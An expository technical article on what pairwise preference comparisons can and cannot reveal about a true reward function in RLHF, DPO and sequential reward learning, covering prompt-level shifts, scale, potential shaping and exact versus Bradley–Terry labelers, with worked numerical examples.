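# Limits on recovering a true reward from pairwise comparisons when labelers make no mistakes

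## How a reward is fitted to comparisons, and what counts as a flawless labeler

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from evidence about what people want. A reward function assigns a number to each thing a system might do. The best-known use of reward learning is in training language models. After a model has learned to predict text from a large corpus, its developers train it further to make its answers helpful, accurate and safe. For much of that work, nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect many of these comparisons, fit a reward function to them, and train the model to produce answers that score highly.

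The method assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a true reward r(x,y), a number that measures how good the response is. The learner has to estimate r from choices between responses, without access to the rewards themselves. Careless or confused labelers cause some of the uncertainty about r, but some would remain even if every label were right, because a choice between two responses carries less information than their two rewards.

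### From a comparison to a loss

A comparison record, written (x, y_w, y_l), consists of a prompt x, the response y_w that the labeler preferred (the winner), and the response y_l that the labeler rejected (the loser). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on answers from several language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The labeler preferred GPT-4's answer, but the record doesn't show whether that was for its accuracy, its length or its cautious tone, or how much better the labeler thought it was.

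Labelers often give more information at first than which response they prefer. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes an eight-point scale, from "A much better" to "B much better", that annotators used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a public website where visitors could declare a tie. Almost everyone then reduces the answers to a chosen and a rejected response before fitting. In HelpSteer3, an NVIDIA dataset, labelers grade each pair from −3 to 3. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) discarded the pairs graded 0, which left 36,000 of 40,000, and trained on the rest with a loss that depends only on which response won.

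To get from choices to numbers, the learner needs an assumption about how choices depend on reward. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y chosen over y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Suppose y has a reward of 3 and y′ a reward of 2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 0.731, so a labeler who follows the model picks y about 73 times in 100. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.953.

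Fitting runs this calculation in reverse. The developer takes a reward model, usually a language model whose final layer has made way for a single numerical output, and adjusts its parameters to make the average of the following loss as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l))

Here r̂ is the reward model's score. If the reward model scores the winner 1 above the loser, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If it scores the winner 1 below, the loss is −log 0.269 = 1.313. Now suppose the same pair is labeled 1,000 times and y wins 731 of them. The average loss is 0.693 for a fitted gap of 0, 0.665 for a gap of 2, and 0.582 for a gap of 1. The loss is lowest when the gap equals the logarithm of the odds, log(731/269) = 1, so the fit has recovered the true difference. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove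 more generally that if the Bradley–Terry model describes the choices and the reward model is flexible enough, minimizing the loss reproduces the choice probability for essentially every pair that occurs in the data.

Both formulas contain only a difference of rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing. Liu and colleagues point out that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, the procedure amounts to logistic regression of the labeler's choice on the difference between the two responses' features.

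### What developers do with the fitted reward

In the classic pipeline, the reward model becomes the target for reinforcement learning. A policy π is the rule by which the language model chooses responses, that is, its probability for each response to each prompt. The developer starts from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model before this stage, and looks for the policy that maximises

average of r̂(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

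The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over responses produced by the new policy, of the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one. The parameter β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Capping the divergence at a fixed KL budget leads to the same family of policies, since each budget corresponds to some value of β. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

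The objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Take two responses that the reference policy produces equally often, with a reward gap of 1. At β = 1 the better response rises from 0.5 to 0.731, at a cost of 0.11 units of KL. (It is the same 0.731 as before because the odds are again e to the power of the gap.) At β = 0.5 it rises to 0.881 and the cost triples to 0.33. At β = 0.1 the policy gives the better response practically every time. The size of the gap therefore matters to the trained policy, as well as its sign. Not every developer keeps the penalty. Wang and colleagues set it to zero in about 800 steps of RLHF, so that nothing in the objective itself held the policy near its starting point.

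Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution above to express the reward through the policy:

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of the loser from that of the winner. What remains goes straight into the Bradley–Terry loss:

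loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

The developer minimises this over the policy directly, without reinforcement learning. Suppose β = 0.1 and the policy has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's. The implied reward gap is 0.1 × log 4 = 0.139, which gives a choice probability of only 0.535. To represent a gap of 1, the policy would have to raise the odds of the winner against the loser by a factor of e^10, about 22,000. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, the substitution can represent every reward that the Bradley–Terry model could express, apart from the amounts that cancel anyway. DPO saves a stage of training but relies on the same comparisons and the same assumption about how people choose.

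Pairwise comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, or with answers that a judge grades against a rubric (a list of criteria), as a standard stage of training. Pairwise reward models remain in use mostly where no program can check the answer. Wang and colleagues trained one on 82,000 pairs but did not use it for mathematics or competitive programming, after an early run that included mathematics prompts lost 2% on a competition benchmark. NVIDIA's newer system, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), routes each training sample to a checker or to a reward model. Its chat specialist is trained mainly by RLHF, which compares every response with a fixed one from another model and averages the scores on each rubric. Many of these reward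 models are now generative, which means they write out an assessment before they score. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses such a model to estimate how likely a response is to beat a fixed reference, then converts the estimate into a Bradley–Terry win rate. *GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules, conventional reward models and generative ones, and notes that the policy can exploit the conventional models more easily. *Olmo 3* (2025) still applies DPO before reinforcement learning. The clearest departure is *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which drops conventional reward models altogether and relies on a generative judge, rubrics and a small set of human annotations.

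### Two kinds of flawless labeler

"The labeler makes no mistakes" can mean two things, and they lead to different conclusions about what the learner can find out.

An exact labeler always picks the response with the higher true reward. If this labeler compares two responses with true rewards of 3 and 2 a thousand times, they pick the better one every time. They would do the same if the rewards were 3 and 2.99.

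A Bradley–Terry labeler chooses at random, with exactly the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model derives from the true reward. For the pair with rewards 3 and 2, this labeler picks the better response about 731 times in a thousand. The other 269 choices are errors by everyday standards, but they don't harm the fit, because the loss already allows for that much randomness. Their frequency determined the gap of 1 in the calculation above. If the rewards were 3 and 2.99, the labeler would pick the better response only about 502 times in a thousand.

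Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that with unlimited data the noisy choices determine more of the reward than the noiseless ones, because exact choices reveal only which response is better. They caution that this advantage depends heavily on the precise form of the noise, and that many other kinds of random error would not reveal the size of a gap in this way.

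Unlimited data is a further idealisation, separate from both. A choice frequency can be estimated only when people label the same pair many times, or when the reward model can generalise from similar pairs. With 100 labels on a pair whose true gap is 1, the observed frequency has a standard error of about 0.044, so a typical estimate of the gap falls between 0.79 and 1.24. A single label records only which response won. Even unlimited data can be incomplete, with endless records of some pairs and none of a response that labelers never saw.

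Real people fit neither description. Lambert notes that preferences drift during labeling, depend on framing and can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Idealised labelers are still useful because they show which problems would remain without labeling mistakes. If perfectly accurate labels of a given kind do not determine some feature of the reward, hiring more careful labelers or training a larger reward model will not resolve it.

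### When an unknown reward does no harm

A reward is identifiable from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely. Comparisons never do, because they depend only on differences in reward. The reward is at best partially identifiable, which means the data determine it only up to some set of changes. Whether that is a problem depends on what the developer wants the reward for, and Skalse and colleagues built a framework to make this question precise.

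They treat a data source as a function f from rewards to data. Put in a true reward, and out comes everything that an unlimited supply of that data would contain. For a Bradley–Terry labeler, f returns the choice probability of every pair; for an exact labeler, it returns the order. They treat an application as a second function, g, from rewards to whatever the developer wants to compute, such as a policy. A learner with unlimited data can narrow the true reward down to the group of rewards that share the same f, and no further. The ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards in a group also share the same g:

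if f(R₁) = f(R₂), then g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all rewards R₁ and R₂

A prompt with two responses, A and B, is enough to illustrate the condition. In this example, the reference policy produces them equally often, and there are three candidates for the true reward.

| Rewards of A and B | Exact labeler picks A | Bradley–Terry labeler picks A | Policy that always gives the best response | KL-regularised policy, β = 1 |
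|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | always | 73.1% of the time | A | A with probability 0.731 |
| 3 and 2 | always | 73.1% of the time | A | A with probability 0.731 |
| 3 and 0 | always | 95.3% of the time | A | A with probability 0.953 |

A learner with data from the Bradley–Terry labeler cannot tell rewards of 1 and 0 from rewards of 3 and 2. This ambiguity is harmless because neither policy changes between those two rows. With data from the exact labeler, the learner cannot tell any of the three rows apart. That is still harmless if the developer only wants the best response to this prompt, but not if they want the KL-regularised policy, which differs in the last row.

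The same labels can thus be sufficient for one purpose and insufficient for another. Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything computed from an object is at least as ambiguous as the object itself, so no later processing of the comparisons can restore a distinction that they lack. Training will still produce one particular reward model, but the network's architecture, its starting point and the optimiser, rather than the labels, determine which of the candidates it is.

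Their theorems concern agents that act over many steps, where a labeler compares whole sequences of actions. Work on language models usually treats the complete response as a single action, and the same condition applies. In either setting, one can list the invariances of the data, meaning the changes to the reward that leave the data exactly the same, and the invariances of the policy. The data don't determine the policy if some change to the reward alters the policy but not the data.

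## Shifts, rescalings and shaping terms that comparisons do not reveal

Ordinary comparison data leaves parts of the true reward undetermined even in the most favourable case, where a Bradley–Terry labeler compares every pair of responses to every prompt an unlimited number of times and the reward model is flexible enough to match all the choice frequencies. Most of this ambiguity is harmless in the usual training setup, but some of it can reverse what the trained policy does if the setup changes.

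### A separate zero point for every prompt

The choice frequencies give the learner every difference in reward between responses to the same prompt. Any two rewards that share all those differences satisfy

r̂(x,y) = r(x,y) + b(x)

where b(x) is the same for all responses to x. It can take any value at one prompt and an unrelated value at the next.

Rafailov and colleagues call two such rewards equivalent, and show that they lead to the same KL-regularised policy as well as the same choices. The proof takes one line. Adding b(x) to the reward turns the weight of each response into

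π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x,y) + b(x))/β) = exp(b(x)/β) · π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The factor exp(b(x)/β) multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt. It also multiplies Z(x), the sum of these weights, so it cancels when each weight is divided by Z(x).

The shift is just as harmless when a developer compares policies by their average reward on a fixed set of prompts. Every policy's average rises by the average of b(x), so the difference between any two policies stays the same. The ratio between their averages does change. A rise in average reward from 1 to 1.2 is a gain of 20%, but if b(x) is 9 for every prompt, the same improvement becomes a rise from 10 to 10.2, or 2%.

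Liu and colleagues describe the same freedom for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Comparisons identify the weights only along directions that affect reward differences. A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its language, cancels out of every difference, so its weight could be anything. Developers therefore either normalise the scores, commonly to an average of zero, or read them only as comparisons.

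DPO has a normalisation built in. The reward that one reads off a DPO policy, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), is the true reward minus β log Z(x). Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, works this out for an engine that an operator can keep or replace, at low or high mileage. The mileage acts as the prompt and the decision as the response. With β = 0.5 and a reference policy that keeps the engine 60% of the time at low mileage and 40% at high mileage, the rewards are:

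| Mileage | Decision | True reward | Reward read off the DPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.000 | 0.239 |
| Low | Replace | −0.500 | −1.261 |
| High | Keep | 0.200 | 0.301 |
| High | Replace | −0.500 | −0.399 |

In both columns, the reward gap between keeping and replacing the engine is 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage, so the choice probabilities match and the policy is exactly right. But the ranking across the two prompts differs between the columns. The true reward is highest for keeping a low-mileage engine, while the DPO reward is highest for keeping a high-mileage one.

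### When the zero point matters

Shifts that differ between prompts can change which responses pass a score threshold. Suppose the two responses to one prompt have true rewards of 3 and 2, and the two responses to another have 1 and 0. If an application shows users only responses that score above 1.5, only the two responses to the first prompt pass under the true reward. Now suppose the reward model adds b = −2 to the true rewards for the first prompt and b = +1 for the second. The scores become 1 and 0 for the first prompt and 2 and 1 for the second. The reward model still ranks each pair correctly, but the only response that passes is the better answer to the second prompt.

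Developers face the same problem when they use a reward model to pick training data from a large pool. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how large this problem is, using a pool of 1,512 responses to 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rate helpfulness from 0 to 4. The study scored the pool with six open reward models and kept the top 30%, or 454 responses, for each model. It then subtracted from each score the model's average score on twelve other responses to the same prompt, and selected again. The subtraction changes only b(x), so it leaves every ranking within a prompt unchanged.

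The average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. These are large drops, since the sets selected by the original scores averaged 3.20 to 3.33 and random selection would have averaged 2.83. For the model with the largest drop, the shift replaced half of the selected responses, and the replacements had an average rating of 2.65, against 3.31 for the responses they displaced. Two closed models used as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, lost 0.10 and 0.22 points under the same shift.

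Three of the six reward models were trained on pairwise preferences with a loss that does not constrain b(x), yet their original zero points were useful. The most likely explanation is that a network applies what it learns about good answers on one prompt to other prompts, so prompts with better answers tend to get higher scores overall, though the loss does not guarantee this.

A second experiment tested whether training could supply the missing information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small Qwen3 models on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. All three versions learned how ratings differed within a prompt. One also learned each prompt's correct average rating, another learned averages shuffled between prompts, and the third had no target for the average. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model with correct averages selected responses rated 0.118 points higher than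 the model with no target did, and 0.111 points higher than the model with shuffled averages did. The model with no target still ranked responses within a prompt most accurately (0.761 against 0.753), so a standard accuracy benchmark would have favoured it even though it was worse at selecting data.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the selection. In the first experiment, the subtraction led to fewer selected responses from prompts whose candidates were mostly good and more from prompts whose candidates were mostly poor. That is worse for a developer who wants the best-rated responses, but one who wants to keep difficult prompts in the dataset might accept it.

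In a conversation, the policy's reply affects which prompt comes next, so the earlier argument, which assumed a fixed set of prompts, does not apply. Suppose a complete answer to a user's question has a reward of 2 and a vague one has a reward of 1. After the complete answer, the user asks a new question. After the vague answer, the user asks for clarification. The best reply to either follow-up has a reward of 1, so the complete answer leads to a total of 3 and the vague answer to a total of 2. If the reward model has b = 2 on requests for clarification, the totals become 3 and 4. A policy trained on the sum of the scores will then learn to be vague, even though the reward model gets every comparison between replies to the same prompt right.

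### The unit of reward

The basic Bradley–Terry model fixes the unit in which reward is measured. A more general version includes a temperature T, which sets how random the choices are:

P(y chosen over y′) = σ((r(x,y) − r(x,y′))/T)

A reward gap of 1 at temperature T = 1 and a gap of 2 at T = 2 both give a 73.1% chance that the labeler picks the higher-reward option. If the learner doesn't know T, it can recover only r/T from the choices, so the reward's scale is undetermined, as are its zero points.

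Replacing r with r/T in the formula for the KL-regularised policy gives weights of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/(Tβ)). An unknown temperature therefore has the same effect as changing the penalty from β to Tβ. In the earlier example of two equally likely responses with a true gap of 1, the policy gives the better one 73.1% of the time at β = 1 and 88.1% at β = 0.5. A labeler with T = 0.5 picks the better response in 88.1% of comparisons, so the fitted gap is 2. Training on that gap with β = 1 produces the policy that the true reward would give at β = 0.5.

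A developer who sets a KL budget avoids the problem, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change which policy has the highest average reward within the budget. Adjusting β until the trained model behaves well has much the same effect. This relies on the temperature T being the same for all prompts, since no single β could compensate if T varied.

The scale does matter when the developer combines the fitted reward with a term in fixed units, such as a length penalty. Suppose one response has a true reward 1 higher than another's but is 150 words longer, and the penalty is 0.5 per hundred words. With the true reward, the longer response scores 0.25 higher after the penalty. If the labeler had T = 2, the fitted gap is only 0.5, so the longer response scores 0.25 lower.

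Comparisons leave more about the reward undetermined if the labeler has several objectives. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let the labeler also answer that two options are equally good, or that they are incomparable because, say, one is faster and the other safer. Under their extension of the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited answers determine differences in the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, the learner can't tell which is which, and if it doesn't know how sensitive the labeler is to conflict between them, it can't tell how far they diverge either. With three or more, infinitely many rotations of the objectives fit the answers equally well. These ambiguities don't affect a policy that maximises the plain sum, but they can affect one that gives the objectives unequal weights.

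### A constant reward for every step

In many applications of reward learning, such as robotics and games, an agent takes a series of actions. It receives a reward R(s,a,s′) for each step, where s is the starting state, a the action and s′ the next state. Its return is the sum of these rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and a lower value gives later rewards less weight. Labelers compare segments of behaviour, and researchers usually assume that they follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the return of each segment in place of the reward of a response.

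Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show how much can go wrong even with unlimited data. In a maze where each step has a reward of −1 until the agent leaves, with no discounting, the best policy is to take the shortest way out. If the reward is +1 per step instead, the agent collects reward for as long as it stays inside, so the best policy is never to leave.

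If labelers compare only segments with the same number of steps, no amount of data separates the two rewards. Adding a constant c to every step adds c·n to the return of every n-step segment, and the difference between two such segments stays the same. Comparisons between segments of different lengths do separate them:

| Comparison in the maze | First option chosen if each step is −1 | First option chosen if each step is +1 |
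|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the exit, or two steps away from it | 50% | 50% |
| A two-step route to the exit, or a four-step route | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| One step, or an empty segment with no steps | 26.9% | 73.1% |

Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in their experiments. Without a stopgap correction, rewards learned this way performed catastrophically in grid worlds where an episode ends at the goal, whether the preferences were simulated or human.

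A constant added to the reward at each step is harmless if all trajectories from a given state have the same length, because it adds the same amount to each of them. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers often run experiments with episodes of a fixed length. The constant is also harmless for a language model that answers once and stops. But if a model can take any number of turns to complete a task and its reward model learned from single turns, a constant added to each turn's score would make it prolong the work or cut it short.

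Single-step comparisons also give no information about the discount factor γ, because the labeler never has to weigh a present reward against a future one. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 two steps later. It should wait if γ = 0.9, which makes the later reward worth 1.62, but not if γ = 0.5, which makes it worth only 0.5. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known uses of RLHF in language models rely on segments of length one.

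### Potential shaping

A constant per step is one example of a change that moves reward around along a trajectory. The most important family of such changes is potential shaping. It starts from a function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to every state, with Φ = 0 at terminal states (those where the task ends). The new reward is

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Each step along a trajectory adds a potential term that the next step subtracts. Over n steps, only the first and last terms remain, so the return changes by γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s_0). For a complete trajectory, the change is −Φ(s_0), which depends only on the starting state.

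For example, suppose a corridor has a start S, a middle M and an exit E, each step has a reward of −1, and γ = 0.9. Walking straight out gives a return of −1 − 0.9 = −1.9. Shaping with Φ(M) = 5 and the other potentials at 0 changes the reward for the step from S to M to −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, and the reward for the step from M to E to −1 − 5 = −6. The first step now has a large positive reward, but the return is still 3.5 − 0.9 × 6 = −1.9. The agent gains nothing by going back to S to collect that reward again, because the step from M to S also has a reward of −6. As Skalse and colleagues recall, Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 and proved that it never changes which policies are optimal.

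The definition also shows when adding a constant to every step is safe. In a task that never ends, with γ below 1, giving all states the same potential k adds (γ − 1)k to every step. With γ = 0.9 and k = −20, that constant is +2, the same change that altered the best policy in the maze. But a maze has an exit, where the potential must be 0, so the step that reaches it gains 20 instead of 2. That 20 equals the discounted value of receiving 2 per step forever, 2/(1 − 0.9), which the agent gives up by leaving. Adding 2 per step without the 20 at the exit is not potential shaping, so it can change the best policy.

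### What different comparisons leave free

Skalse and colleagues determine exactly what two kinds of comparison leave unknown about the reward, assuming the learner sees unlimited choices made by a Bradley–Terry labeler and knows the temperature and the discount factor.

In Theorem 3.8, labelers compare fragments of behaviour of any length, starting in any state. Their choices determine the reward of every possible step. The reward can still take any value on steps that can never happen, such as walking through a wall, and this freedom is called a mask of impossible transitions. The proof compares a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is 0 by definition. If the labeler picks the step with probability p, its reward is T · log(p/(1−p)). In the last row of the maze table, 26.9% gives −1 and 73.1% gives +1.

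Instead of comparing one step with an empty fragment, which may seem odd, a labeler could compare a fragment of n steps with the same fragment plus one more step. The two returns differ by γⁿ times the reward of the extra step. Comparisons between fragments of any length therefore leave little ambiguity about the reward, because they can isolate the reward of a single step, while comparisons of equal length only set one step against another.

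In Theorem 3.9, labelers compare only complete trajectories that begin in a possible starting state. The reward can still vary in two ways. One is potential shaping in which all starting states have the same potential k, which changes every return by −k. The other is a mask of unreachable transitions, which now include any step the agent could never reach from the start. Because the labeler sees only totals, the learner can't tell how the reward is divided among the steps. In the corridor, step rewards of −1 and −1 fit the comparisons as well as 3.5 and −6. Skalse and colleagues find that neither kind of change prevents the learner from computing an optimal policy in the same environment.

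The prompt-level shift b(x) is potential shaping with Φ(x) = −b(x) if one treats the prompt as a starting state. The theorem requires a single k for all starting states because the labelers in its setting also compare trajectories with different starts. In RLHF, both responses normally answer the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own constant.

### Using the reward in a new environment

These guarantees hold for the environment in which the labelers made their comparisons. Developers often want to use the reward in a different environment, for instance after training a robot in simulation. The masks are then the most obvious danger. If a door was locked during training but is open in deployment, no labeler has compared what lies behind it, and the learned reward there depends on how the network generalises.

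Potential shaping is safer because it preserves the optimal policies in every environment, provided that the discount factor stays the same. If γ changes, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and the optimal policy can change. In the corridor, the shaped rewards are 3.5 for the step from S to M and −6 for either step out of M. With γ = 0.5, walking straight out gives 3.5 − 3 = 0.5, going back to the start once before leaving gives 3.5 − 3 + 0.875 − 0.75 = 0.625, and walking back and forth forever gives 0.667. The best policy under the shaped rewards is therefore never to leave, but under the true reward of −1 per step it is still to walk straight out.

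Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger negative result in Theorem 4.2, but for other kinds of data. Suppose that opening a door leads to room A or room B with equal probability, and that the true reward is 2 for A and 0 for B, which averages 1. A reward of 102 for A and −100 for B has the same average, so someone who knows the odds would open the door in the same circumstances under either reward, and demonstrations of their behaviour can't distinguish the two. If the door in the new environment leads to A nine times in ten, the average is 1.8 under the true reward and 81.8 under the other.

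The theorem generalises this example to any data that depend on the reward only through its average over the possible next states. If a new environment changes the next-state probabilities of some actions, then for any average rewards we choose for those actions, some reward function produces them in the new environment and still fits all such data from the old one. The old data therefore put essentially no constraint on the learned reward for those actions. The result applies to demonstrations by optimal or noisily optimal experts, and to anything else that can be computed from a Q-function (the expected return of each action in each state).

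Bradley–Terry comparisons of fragments or complete trajectories do reveal this redistribution, because the labelers judge what actually happened. Given one fragment that ends in room A and one that ends in room B, they would pick A 88.1% of the time if the reward gap is 2 and practically always if it is 202. The redistribution also requires a reward that can vary with the state the agent reaches, not just with the current state and action.

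The risks of using a reward learned from comparisons in a new environment therefore come from steps that nobody could compare and from a change in the discount factor γ, which sets how much the future counts. The vague answer in the earlier conversation shows the effect of changing γ. Labels on single turns determine the reward as if γ were 0, and with γ = 0 potential shaping reduces to subtracting Φ(s), which is a prompt-level shift. Adding up the scores over a whole conversation uses the same reward with γ = 1, where the shifts no longer cancel.

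## Exact choices reveal the order of rewards but not the gaps

An exact labeler always picks the response with the higher reward, so even unlimited choices reveal only the order of the rewards for responses to the same prompt. Unlimited choices by a Bradley–Terry labeler also reveal every gap between those rewards.

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program, which can end up broken (A), partly working (B) or fully working (C). If the true rewards of A, B and C are (0, 1, 10), a partial repair is hardly better than none. If they are (0, 9, 10), it is nearly as good as a full repair. A labeler who compares these outcomes in pairs and makes no mistakes prefers B to A, C to B and C to A in both cases.

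Now suppose the agent can either apply a small patch, which always leads to B, or rewrite the program, which leads to C or A with equal probability. The rewrite has an average reward of 5. The agent should therefore rewrite if the rewards are (0, 1, 10) and patch if they are (0, 9, 10). Exact comparisons of the outcomes can't settle which, however many the learner collects. The choices of a Bradley–Terry labeler can:

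| Comparison | Exact labeler, either reward | Bradley–Terry labeler, (0, 1, 10) | Bradley–Terry labeler, (0, 9, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B chosen over A | always | 0.731 | 0.9999 |
| C chosen over B | always | 0.9999 | 0.731 |
| C chosen over A | always | 0.99995 | 0.99995 |

If the rewards are (0, 1, 10), the Bradley–Terry labeler picks the broken program over the partly working one about 27% of the time, which shows that their rewards are close. In economists' terms, the exact labeler supplies ordinal information (which outcome is better), while the Bradley–Terry labeler also supplies cardinal information (how the sizes of the differences compare).

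### What an order leaves open

If an exact labeler compares only responses to the same prompt, replacing the true reward r with h(r), where h is any strictly increasing function, changes none of the answers. For example, h could turn rewards of 0, 1 and 10 into 0, 9 and 10. Each prompt can have its own h, so exact choices leave much more of the reward undetermined than Bradley–Terry choices, which leave only a prompt-level shift b(x).

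An increasing function of the true reward keeps the best response on top, so not knowing the gaps is harmless if the policy can give the best response to every prompt. It can do harm when outcomes depend on chance, as in the repair example, or when a policy has to give up quality on one prompt to gain it on another.

For an agent that takes several steps, an order can reveal more, because rewards add up. Suppose the agent can repeat a step whose reward is either 1 or 9, and another step has a reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking the first step twice is worth 1.9 or 17.1 in total. An exact labeler who compares this with taking the second step once will prefer the second step if the repeated step's reward is 1, and the two repeated steps if it is 9.

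How far this goes depends on the environment. In Theorem 3.10, Skalse and colleagues give bounds for an exact labeler who compares fragments of behaviour of any length:

- In every environment, the order stays the same if one multiplies all rewards by a positive number or changes the rewards of impossible steps.
- Apart from changes to impossible steps, the only other changes that can preserve the order are increasing functions that keep zero at zero. (Zero is fixed because the labeler can compare a step with an empty fragment.)

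Some environments reach each bound. If steps combine freely, the order can determine the reward up to scale. Otherwise, it may determine only how the steps rank and which of them have positive, zero or negative reward. If the labeler instead follows a Bradley–Terry model with known temperature, the same comparisons determine the reward of every step except the impossible ones, in every environment.

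Knox and colleagues prove that exact comparisons of segments can fail to identify the best policy, and they give two separate reasons. One is that outcomes can depend on chance, as in the repair example. In their example, a safe action has a reward of 0, and a risky action either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal probability. An exact labeler ranks the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, whether the win is worth 11 or 9. But the risky action is better on average than the safe one if the win is worth 11, and worse if it is worth 9.

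The other reason applies even when nothing is random. Suppose an agent can leave a building directly, with a reward of −3, or take a two-step detour. The detour is better if each step has a reward of −1, for a total of −2, but worse if each has a reward of −2, for a total of −4. An exact labeler who compares single steps prefers a detour step to the direct exit in both cases, so the labels don't show which route is better. Knox and colleagues show how to build such a case for segments of any fixed length. A Bradley–Terry labeler would prefer the detour step 88.1% of the time if its reward is −1 and 73.1% of the time if it is −2. These rates distinguish the two rewards, although comparisons of equal length would still not reveal a constant added to the reward of every step.

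### What the Bradley–Terry loss does with exact labels

Developers usually use the Bradley–Terry loss whether or not their labelers behave as the model assumes. On a pair where the better response always wins, the loss keeps falling as the fitted gap grows, from 0.313 for a gap of 1 to 0.0067 for a gap of 5 and 0.000045 for a gap of 10, but it never reaches zero. A Bradley–Terry labeler sometimes picks the worse response, which adds more to the loss the larger the gap is and so keeps the fitted gap from growing indefinitely. An exact labeler never picks the worse response, so no finite set of scores minimises the loss.

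Nor does the loss favour the true proportions along the way. Added up over the three pairs in the repair example, it is:

| Fitted scores of A, B and C | Total loss on exact labels |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 10 | 0.3134 |
| 0, 9, 10 | 0.3134 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 0.0135 |
| 0, 10, 20 | 0.0001 |

Evenly spaced scores do better than either candidate for the true reward. If the three scores start out equal and can move independently, gradient descent keeps B exactly halfway between A and C, the only position where the patch and the rewrite look equally good.

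The overall size of the gaps depends on how the developer keeps them finite. With a penalty of k times the sum of the squared scores, the fitted gap between neighbouring outcomes is 1.76 for k = 0.05, 3.39 for k = 0.005 and 5.25 for k = 0.0005. Without a penalty, the gap grows roughly with the logarithm of training time, so training ten times as long adds about 2.3. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023), which describes a method for learning from preferences without a separate reward model, uses such a penalty to prevent unbounded rewards. It also notes that many other methods stop training the reward model once its accuracy passes a threshold. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so this threshold does not check their sizes.

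Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, restate Ford's 1957 condition for a finite fit, using sports teams as the items. All the estimates are finite if and only if there is no way to split the teams into two groups such that one group won every game between them. (*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) also credits Zermelo, who studied the problem in 1929.) *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states the condition using a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison. The fit is finite and unique, up to a shift, exactly when the arrows lead from any item to any other.

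Exact labels on responses with different rewards always fail this test, because every arrow points from a higher reward to a lower one. In the repair example, C alone forms a group that has won every comparison with the other responses. If the data contain one correct label for each pair plus a single reversed label in which A beats C, the arrows form a loop and the fitted gaps fall from infinity to 0.42. Butler and Whelan remark that when a fitting procedure reaches its iteration limit, it is usually because some estimates are not finite.

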